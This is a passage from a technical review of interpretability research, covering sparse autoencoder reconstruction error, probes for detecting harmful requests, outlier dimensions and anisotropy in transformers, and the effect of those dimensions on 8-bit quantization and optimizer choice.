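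A sparse autoencoder can approximate a circle with seven directions, one per day and about 51° apart. Suppose the model also represents midnight on Tuesday as a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If only one direction can be active, the nearest is about 26° away, and the best reconstruction misses 19% of the point's squared length. Two active directions can reconstruct the point exactly. The circle therefore uses activations that other features could have used, but it does not by itself create an error that no autoencoder can remove. A wider autoencoder might also use its new directions to divide the circle more finely. Bussmann and colleagues (2024), whom Engels and colleagues cite, found that larger autoencoders learn finer versions of old features as well as new ones.

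In the same July 2024 notes from Anthropic, Olah argued that circles do not seriously threaten the theory. The important properties, in his view, are that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to its length, and a circular feature can have both. If representations broke these rules, it would be "back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues (2024) found representations that may break them in small recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks. These representations resembled the layers of an onion and did not lie in separate linear subspaces. Similar representations in a large language model would be a natural source of nonlinear error, but there is much less evidence for them there than for circles.

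### Flaws in the training objective

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few directions, which is not the same as finding the directions the network uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves how far the two can come apart for a TopK autoencoder. Suppose every activation is a multiple of a single direction, x = av, where v has length 1. Take any direction u at right angles to v and an angle θ below 90°, and let the autoencoder learn

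d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

The u parts cancel when the two are added, so

av = (a / 2 cos θ)(d₊ + d₋)

and the reconstruction is perfect for positive a. (The same two directions with opposite signs deal with negative a.) If cos θ is 0.1, both directions are 84° away from v and each has strength 5a. A researcher who removes one of them to test its importance gets a squared error 25 times the squared length of the original activation. A second autoencoder can use a different u and learn directions almost at right angles to these, also with zero error.

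A penalty on the sum of the strengths would discourage this solution, because the sum is 10a here and only a for the true direction. TopK has no such penalty. More generally, the proof means that a small error is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they also found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while autoencoders from different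 random starts still have little more in common than expected by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights often score about as well as those trained on trained networks.

These results explain why autoencoders might learn wrong directions, which could cause some of the error they introduce. The results do not show how much of the error in a real language model has this cause.

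### Does the missing part matter in practice?

An incomplete reconstruction might still be good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether this is true for detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the activations of a Gemma 2 chat model, then tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

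An ordinary linear probe, which weighs all the dimensions of an activation, was almost perfect on both the familiar and the new data. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder direction could not fit the training data well. Classifiers that used about 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The team had expected them to do better there, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

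The researchers also measured more directly what autoencoders leave out, by training a linear probe on the full reconstruction x̂ without limiting it to a few directions. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on x on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that helps a classifier generalize.

The autoencoders did help reveal that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team removed this clue before making the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. The paper also tested classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard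 methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, questioned their reasoning. He argued that even an autoencoder that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce classifiers that generalize better, so the experiment tested a belief about sparse classifiers more than it tested autoencoders. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the directions to choose which ones a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision also rested on other failed applications and on known defects such as missing features. The team member added that such a large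 gap implied that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks's objection is a good one against the classifiers that use few directions, but weaker against the probe on the full reconstruction, which had no such restriction. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that the model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one behind the labels, and suggested predicting the model's later behaviour, such as whether it refuses. Nobody in the exchange reported trying this.

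### The laboratories' positions since then

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted its whole programme away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards problems whose solutions it can test directly, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

Anthropic made a similar change about a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now prioritises work that can help AI safety within about 18 months. He cites the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern urgency and do not resolve the scientific question about the residual.

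Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, including a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation (*Circuits Updates*, 2026), but its newer tools work differently. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turn activations into text, on the grounds that experts still had to interpret the output of earlier tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads concepts out of a middle layer with one linear map, computed by averaging how small changes in that layer affect later ones. The lens does not try to reconstruct the whole activation, so it has no reconstruction error to explain, but it also gives no measure of what it misses.

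Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) questions whether networks need decomposing at all. Cammarata helped describe the neuron that responds to cats and cars, but he now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in that network, and he blames flaws in its architecture and weak tools instead. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also reports that most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, and much of the "dark matter" would be a by-product of approximating one network with another. This is an informal working hypothesis, and it must still account for the low scores neurons received in Bricken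 and colleagues' blind comparison.

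## Why do a few dimensions of the hidden state take extreme values?

If rotating the residual stream leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, no single dimension should stand out. The first sign that some dimensions do came from a study of a different question. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The measurements relied on cosine similarity:

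cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In an isotropic layer, vectors point evenly in all directions, so random pairs average 0. Ethayarajh found that every layer except ELMo's input layer was anisotropic. In GPT-2, the average for random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, as if any two words meant nearly the same. Ethayarajh called this surprising, suggested that anisotropy might be inherent in making vectors depend on context, and corrected the other measurements by subtracting the average.

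A single large coordinate can have this effect. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If both gain a fifth coordinate of 10, their dot product becomes 100 and the squared length of each becomes 104. Their similarity is then 100/104 ≈ 0.96, although the first four coordinates are as unrelated as before. More generally, if two vectors share one coordinate of size c, and their other d − 1 coordinates are unrelated and have a typical size s, then

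cos(u, v) ≈ c² / (c² + (d − 1)s²)

With 768 dimensions, a shared coordinate 28 times the typical size gives a similarity of 0.5, and one 83 times the typical size gives 0.9.

### Three groups find the same dimensions

*Catch the "Tails" of BERT* (Luo, November 2020) reported dimensions with extreme values in BERT-base and RoBERTa. Luo took one token from each of 1,000 sentences and recorded its vector in all 12 layers of BERT-base. Dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.3% of the 12,000 vectors (96.6% in a 2021 revision). In RoBERTa, a BERT model with an improved training procedure, dimension 588 always held the largest value and dimension 77 usually held the smallest. Setting these dimensions to zero made the vectors nearly isotropic.

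Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found such dimensions independently while studying pruning. They looked at the learned scales and shifts of the LayerNorm that ends each BERT layer. In uncased BERT-base, dimensions 308 and 381 had unusually large scales and shifts across layers. Versions of the same model from different providers had outliers in different dimensions, sometimes with opposite signs. Training therefore seems to produce outliers consistently, though the dimensions in which they appear vary by chance.

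This LayerNorm also weakens the argument that all dimensions are equivalent. In BERT it acts on the residual stream itself and treats each dimension separately, so rotating the stream would change the computation. Newer models normalize only the copy that enters each block, so the argument applies better to them.

Later in 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, made the connection to anisotropy exact. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, and dimension i contributes

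CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension supplied 88% of an average similarity of 0.51. In layer 11 of XLNet, another language model, one dimension supplied more than 99% of an average of 0.98. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution from any one dimension was 3%.

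Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions, which they called "rogue", affect which pairs of tokens look most alike. After they removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11, similarities computed from the other 767 explained only 5% of the variation in the original similarities. A dimension with the same large value for every token would have raised all similarities without changing their order.

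To correct for this, they standardized each dimension by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in almost all layers of the four models they tested, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. A handful of dimensions had caused much of the apparent decline that led earlier studies, which relied on cosine similarity, to conclude that the last layers represent word meaning poorly.

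### What happens without these dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions by setting their scale and shift to zero in every layer, which changes 24 numbers per dimension in a 12-layer model. Disabling RoBERTa's two outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85 (a perplexity of about 7 to about 2,600), while disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.00. Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with some words missing, the damaged model filled the gaps with nonsense and also corrupted words it could see.

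They also disabled both of BERT's outliers after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), and the score on a test of sentence similarity fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. Disabling dimension 308 alone lowered that score by 23.4 points but lowered the score on a test of grammatical judgement by only 2.2. Disabling dimension 381 alone lowered the similarity score by 4.4 points and the grammar score by 22.2.

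Other results from the same period seem to contradict this. Luo's revised paper reports that simple classifiers performed about as well on vectors without the outliers, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Much of the conflict probably comes from where each group removed the dimensions. Luo edited vectors that the network had already computed, and Timkey and van Schijndel changed one of the last four layers at a time. When Kovaleva and colleagues limited their intervention to BERT's last layer, it also did little harm, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers. The dimensions therefore matter mainly because later layers use them. The effect also varies between models. In a larger GPT-2 model, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though disabling six at once raised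 perplexity more than 300-fold.

The damage does not prove that the outliers contain much information. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both BERT dimensions before fine-tuning, the final scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than normal, so fine-tuning let the rest of the network largely compensate. All of these ablations also replaced the outliers with zero rather than with their average values. If a dimension is close to −10 for almost every token, zero is an abnormal value, and later layers might fail simply because they were trained on values near −10.

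### Position embeddings

BERT adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each position in the text, to the initial vector of the token at that position. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao argued that the outliers originate in these embeddings and that LayerNorm passes them on from layer to layer. They traced BERT's outlier to the first position, which [CLS] always occupies, and suggested that a large value there might help the model distinguish it from all other positions.

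To test whether position embeddings cause the outliers, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with and without them, and the model without them had no outliers. However, its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other model. A model that cannot tell the order of words learns much less about language, so poor learning, rather than the lack of position information, might explain the missing outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues had seen outliers emerge in a small BERT model after about 50,000 training steps, roughly when the loss began to fall, which makes this alternative more plausible. They also found that zeroing selected weights in BERT's input embeddings, including the position embeddings, did not remove the abnormal values from later layers. Luo and colleagues themselves described position as only part of the explanation, because some anisotropy remained after they removed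 the outliers.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, found no major outliers in the last layer of multilingual BERT, even though it has position embeddings. The dimension that contributed most to the average similarity accounted for about 4% of it, compared with 39% in English BERT. The paper concluded that position embeddings cannot be responsible for the outliers.

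This counterexample was weak. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, examined a slightly different version of multilingual BERT and found two strong outliers in layer 8, which together accounted for 0.55 of an average similarity of 0.73. In the last layer, the largest contribution was only 0.03 out of 0.61, or about 5%, close to Rajaee and Pilehvar's figure. The two studies may therefore differ mainly in which layer they examined. Kovaleva and colleagues had already found outlier weights in multilingual BERT, and disabling them raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92.

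Even a solid counterexample would show only that position embeddings are not sufficient to produce outliers. Luo's experiment tested whether they are necessary, but its result is hard to interpret because the model without them performed so poorly.

### Token frequency

A few tokens, such as "the" and the full stop, make up a large share of any text, while most tokens are rare. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, proposed that outlier dimensions result from this imbalance. They first repeated the earlier ablation with five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base. Disabling 48 parameters out of 110 million reduced accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%.

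They then found that the size of a token's value in the outlier dimensions correlated with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions, but it was not always strongest in the layers where disabling the dimension hurt the model's predictions most. For dimension 381, both effects were greatest in the middle layers. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the dimension did the most harm in the late ones.

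To test for a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They then measured MNLI accuracy with and without each model's most damaging outlier:

| Training text | Full model | Without the outlier | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A [SEP] token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 points |
| A [SEP] token after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 points |
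| As in the first row, but with rare tokens in place of many frequent ones | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 points |

Flattening the distribution almost removed the effect in the third model, which supports the frequency explanation. This experiment is cleaner than training without position embeddings because the altered model was only about three points worse than the others. Puccetti and colleagues still acknowledge that the model's lower quality might explain part of the difference.

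The second model is harder to explain. Its training text contained roughly a tenth as many [SEP] tokens, so if these very frequent tokens drove the effect, removing the outlier should have done less damage, but it did more. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one important outlier relies on it more heavily. That is possible, but they trained only one model for each type of text, so chance could also have played a part.

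Puccetti and colleagues also found damaging outliers in a vision transformer. Disabling two of its dimensions reduced accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of image from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in protein and audio models, and attributed this to the models' small vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But image patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary, so word frequency in the ordinary sense cannot explain the vision result. The team thought that position and frequency might both play a role.

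### Task knowledge

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) studied what the dimensions contain after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each. They then tried to solve each task using only the dimension whose values varied most, choosing one answer if the value was above a threshold and the other if it was below.

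In GPT-2 this worked well. Accuracy on classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 91.7%, compared with 91.8% for the full model, and the average drop in accuracy over the five tasks was 2.85%. The average drop was 16.33% in BERT and 19.23% in RoBERTa, so Rudman and colleagues warned against generalizing from one model to others. Even in BERT, a different outlier dimension sometimes worked almost as well as the full model. On a question-answering task, using the fifth-largest reduced accuracy by only 0.56%.

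These results show that outlier dimensions can hold useful information, so they are hard to dismiss as noise. The results do not explain why the dimensions arise, because outliers exist before fine-tuning. The method is also somewhat circular. Fine-tuning for a task with two answers pushes the two groups of inputs apart, which increases the variance of whichever dimensions separate them. The researchers then selected a dimension for its high variance.

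### A constant preference for common words

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what some outlier dimensions do. The researchers examined the last layer of eight newer models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 50,000 pieces of text. In each model, between 4 and 36 dimensions were extreme for at least half of the inputs, whereas massive activations occur at very few tokens.

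Macocco and colleagues tested Pythia-12B's next-token predictions on 50,000 texts. Setting the model's 36 outlier dimensions to zero reduced its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only these 36 dimensions and set the other 5,084 to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the texts.

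The mechanism follows from how the model computes its output. The score of token t is the sum

score(t) = Σᵢ Uₜᵢ hᵢ

where h is the final hidden state and U is the matrix that converts it into scores. If dimension k has about the same value c for every text, its term Uₜₖc is a constant bonus or penalty for token t. In Pythia, the outlier dimensions together gave favoured tokens such as "the" a bonus of about 5. A bonus of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150 relative to a token that receives none.

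Macocco and colleagues found that the bonus for "the" remained even when Pythia predicted a less common token, such as "States", whether or not the prediction was correct. The other dimensions had outweighed the bonus, so the outliers provide a default guess that the rest of the hidden state corrects.

Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, disabling the outliers barely affected accuracy. In Stable-12B, it reduced accuracy sharply but also made the predictions less varied. Pythia's training history suggests that the outliers begin to implement a strategy the model has already learned. After 500 steps, Pythia overpredicted common words but had only one outlier dimension. Many more appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and from then on disabling them reduced accuracy.

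Puccetti and colleagues had observed the opposite in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often without its outliers. BERT differs from these models in design and training, but the outliers' location may also matter. Most of the outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers, so they probably differ in kind from BERT's, which are outliers across much of the network.

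### Several phenomena under one name

The studies also define an outlier differently, and this limits how far one study's explanation applies to the dimensions in another:

| Study | What makes a dimension an outlier |
|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | LayerNorm scale and shift both far from the mean, in at least half the layers (with looser limits for some models) |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Large contribution to average cosine similarity |
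| Puccetti and colleagues | Large LayerNorm weights across layers and severe damage to MNLI accuracy when disabled |
| Rudman and colleagues | Variance at least five times the average |
| Macocco and colleagues | Typical value among the most extreme 1% in the layer |

A dimension that is 50 for every token has no variance, so it would be an outlier by the second and fifth definitions but not by the fourth.

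Token frequency is the best-supported influence on outlier dimensions in language models, with evidence from both correlations and a retraining experiment. In the last layer of several newer models, outlier dimensions also have a specific function, which is to maintain a constant preference for common tokens. Position has become harder to defend as a general explanation, because Llama, Mistral and Pythia models all have outlier dimensions in their last layers but do not add position embeddings to the residual stream. They instead mark position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention blocks.

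Neither explanation accounts for why the extreme values line up with individual dimensions. A large shared component that marks a position or favours common words could instead be a single direction spread over hundreds of dimensions. BERT's LayerNorm may explain why it is concentrated in a few, and later work also examined the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

The outliers explain only part of the anisotropy that Ethayarajh reported. The last layer of multilingual BERT is anisotropic although no dimension dominates it, which contradicts Timkey and van Schijndel's view that anisotropy is essentially an artefact of a few dimensions. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore treat outliers as one form of a wider phenomenon. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found anisotropy in models that read characters and in transformers for other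 kinds of data, so word frequency cannot be the only cause. It proposes that queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, which lets attention focus more sharply.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, return to token frequency as a contributing cause. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, they found that the vectors of frequent tokens moved less during training than those of rare ones (correlation about −0.5). They argue that this hides the curved structure of the data and favours a few dominant directions. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, and one of its two models did not show it on average. They also cite evidence that anisotropy may sometimes help a model.

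Outlier dimensions remain common enough that researchers routinely check for them. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an equal share would be 0.02%. *Everyone Was Right* (October 2026), a study of how language models represent words, still reported measurements both with and without standardizing each dimension. For one small model, a main measure was 0.095 either way.

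## Why did outlier dimensions become important when models were compressed?

Researchers first reported outlier dimensions in BERT while comparing word vectors or studying pruning. The dimensions became a practical problem when engineers tried to store a model's activations in eight bits, because one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the others.

### What one large value does to the rest

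The simplest 8-bit method, absmax quantization, stores each number x as a whole number q between −127 and 127:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|)

To restore the number, the computer multiplies q by max|x| / 127, which is the step between neighbouring levels. Here are five ordinary values, stored first on their own and then together with an outlier of 60:

| Original value | Stored without outlier | Restored | Stored with outlier | Restored |
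|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.47 |
| −0.8 | −51 | −0.80 | −2 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 | 95 | 1.50 | 3 | 1.42 |
| −2.0 | −127 | −2.00 | −4 | −1.89 |
| 60 | – | – | 127 | 60 |

The outlier increases the step from 0.016 to 0.47, so 0.1 rounds to 0 and 0.3 rounds to 0.47. Values of these sizes occur in real models. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured a median magnitude of 58 for the most common outlier in a model with 13 billion parameters, while other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. If the largest value is 60, that range gets only 15 of the 255 levels. With four bits, where the levels run from −7 to 7, everything in the range rounds to zero.

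Engineers could instead fit the scale to the ordinary values and reduce anything larger to the top of that range. The 60 would then become 2, an error that could matter because the BERT ablations had shown that models can depend heavily on these dimensions.

A separate scale for each token does not help either, because an outlier dimension is extreme for most tokens. A separate scale for each dimension would isolate the outlier, but it slows down matrix multiplication. With one scale s for the activations and one scale t for the weights, an output is

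yᵢ ≈ t · s · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼqⱼ

where W and q contain only whole numbers. The computer adds up the products and rescales once. If every dimension has its own scale sⱼ, the scales stay inside the sum and the computer has to rescale repeatedly.

### Eight-bit BERT

In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort converted fine-tuned BERT models to eight bits and tested them on eight language tasks. The average score fell from 83.06 to 71.03. Quantizing only the weights did not lower the average (83.23), so almost all the loss came from quantizing the activations.

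To find which activations caused the loss of accuracy, Bondarenko and colleagues quantized all the activations except one kind at a time. Accuracy on the MNLI test was 42.7% with every activation quantized. It rose to 82.6% when they left only the running sum after each feed-forward block unquantized, and to 81.2% when they did this only in layers 10 and 11. The sum had outliers in a few dimensions, often at [SEP] tokens. The team proposed storing the sum in 16 bits, or dividing its dimensions into groups and giving each group its own scale.

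### A sharp change at 6.7 billion parameters?

Dettmers and colleagues examined how the problem changes with model size. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because quantization stopped harming the model once they treated all larger values separately. They set the percentages so that only one dimension would qualify in their smallest model.

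In a model with 6 billion parameters, the outliers affected 62% of the layers and 28% of the positions. In one with 6.7 billion, they affected all the layers and 75% of the positions, and the median magnitude of the most common outlier was 40, up from 17. Dettmers and colleagues called this a phase shift and blamed it for the failure of 8-bit methods in large models.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the models come from different families. The smaller is EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the larger is one of Meta's Fairseq models. Among the Fairseq models, outliers affected 47% of positions at 1.3 billion parameters, 18% at 2.7 billion and 75% at 6.7 billion, with no models between those sizes. Dettmers and colleagues also found that the change looks gradual when plotted against perplexity, and concluded that size is only one of several factors.

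The damage from quantization does not jump at 6.7 billion parameters either. These are their perplexities for the Fairseq models:

| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

The simple method worsens results by 0.7 points at 2.7 billion parameters, 1.3 at 6.7 billion and 6.6 at 13 billion. It does even more harm to the smallest model tested, which we would not expect from scale alone.

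Dettmers and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions, at most seven per model, to zero. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed seven random dimensions. As with the BERT ablations, setting the dimensions to zero probably exaggerates how much information they carry.

Their solution, LLM.int8(), splits each matrix multiplication in two. With O for the set of dimensions that contain an outlier,

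XW ≈ Σⱼ∈O XⱼWⱼ (in 16 bits) + S · Σⱼ∉O XⱼWⱼ (in 8 bits)

where S restores the scale of the 8-bit part. In the example above, the 60 would go into the 16-bit part and the other five values would get their small step back. The method also gives each token, and each column of the weight matrix, its own scale. More than 99.9% of the values stay in eight bits, so BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, needed only about half the memory. A server with eight consumer graphics cards could now run a model of that size. The extra work takes time, however. For a large matrix multiplication, the method was 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at the size of a 175-billion-parameter model, but slower at 6.7 billion.

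### Scale or training choices?

BLOOM-176B was also evidence against a simple link with scale. It lost little accuracy in eight bits, while OPT-175B, a Meta model of almost the same size, lost a lot. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) suspected the training settings. For *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, they trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying four settings while keeping the architecture the same.

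Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the models more robust to quantization. With a decay of 0.1, 8-bit quantization reduced accuracy on eight tasks by an average of 0.09%, compared with 1.36% for a decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, also helped. High levels of dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the models less robust. The 16-bit number format used in training also mattered. With a weight decay of 0.01, quantization lowered average accuracy from 64.9% to 63.9% after training in fp16, but raised it from 65.4% to 65.9% after training in bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes.

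Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train a 52-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy was 77.3% in 16 bits and 77.4% in eight. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, had lost about 42% of its accuracy in the earlier tests by Dettmers and colleagues.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dettmers and colleagues described existing models and did not claim that size was the only cause of outliers. They did say that outliers appeared to be universal, which the other study contradicts. None of the 6-billion-parameter models that Ahmadian and colleagues trained had any outlier dimensions by Dettmers and colleagues' definition.

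But when Ahmadian and colleagues measured outliers relative to the other values, counting anything more than four standard deviations above a token's mean, their fully trained 6-billion-parameter model had seven. Good settings may therefore shrink outliers without removing them. The settings also explain only a small part of OPT's problems, since the worst variant lost just 1.73%. OPT's architecture, data or length of training probably contributed too.

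### Attention heads with nothing to add

Training settings influence how large the outliers become, but do not explain why a network produces them. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) traced them to attention heads that leave a token's hidden state unchanged. In the feed-forward outputs of BERT's layers 10 and 11, more than 97% of the outliers occurred at [SEP] tokens, full stops and commas. Some heads gave these tokens nearly all their attention, and because the tokens' value vectors were close to zero, the heads added almost nothing to the residual stream.

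This requires extreme scores because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a head has to put 99.9% of its attention on one of 128 tokens, and the other 127 have equal scores. The favoured token's score must be higher by

ln(127 × 999) ≈ 11.8

and every further tenfold reduction in the remaining attention requires another 2.3. LayerNorm shrinks large values before they reach the attention block, so the previous feed-forward block has to write a very large value to create such a gap. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, training keeps pushing for a larger gap and the outliers keep growing.

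To test this explanation, Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT with a modified softmax that can output exact zeros. In one version, any attention weight below about 0.03 became zero. The largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity after 8-bit quantization fell from 1,294 to 4.55, close to the ordinary model's 4.49 in full precision. A version that allowed exact ones but not exact zeros did not help, as expected under this explanation.

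The results for OPT were less consistent. In a model with 125 million parameters, the modified softmax increased 8-bit perplexity from 21.2 to 37.2, which the team could not explain. Adding a learned gate that could switch off each head's output worked better. At 1.3 billion parameters, converting the gated model to eight bits still raised its perplexity from 12.2 to 30.0, compared with a rise to 990 for the ordinary model. Idle heads therefore seem to cause many outliers but not all the damage from compression. This explanation also fits outliers at particular tokens better than it fits dimensions that are extreme for nearly every token.

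### The optimizer

It is also unclear why the extreme values line up with single dimensions, since a network could do the same computation with its residual stream rotated. Elhage and colleagues investigated this in "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream", using a model with 200 million parameters. They measured the kurtosis of each hidden state across its dimensions and found it was far higher than the value of about 3 expected if no dimension is special.

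Researchers first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They then rotated the trained model's residual stream, and its loss barely changed, so the model probably doesn't use individual dimensions to avoid rounding errors.

Elhage and colleagues next trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all the blocks shared one rotation, kurtosis in the residual stream fell to 3 but stayed high in the coordinates the blocks computed in. When every block had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so the alignment seems to be a side effect of training that arises when all the blocks share coordinates. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, although they said they had not proved it.

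Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient and v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to

m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Suppose two weights have the gradient (4, 1). Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to (4, 1), whichever coordinates describe the weights. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), because it divides each gradient by its own size. If the same two weights are described in coordinates rotated by 45°, the gradient becomes (3.54, −2.12) and Adam's step (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post that follows up on this work, makes the same point about whole networks. Rotating the parameters, training and undoing the rotation gives the same network with gradient descent, but a different one with Adam.

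Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimizers directly on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each weight separately | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
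| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The paper's own optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's step and rotates the step back. Gradient descent with momentum produced almost no outliers and reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so poor learning cannot explain the lack of outliers here, although it might in the RoBERTa model without position embeddings.

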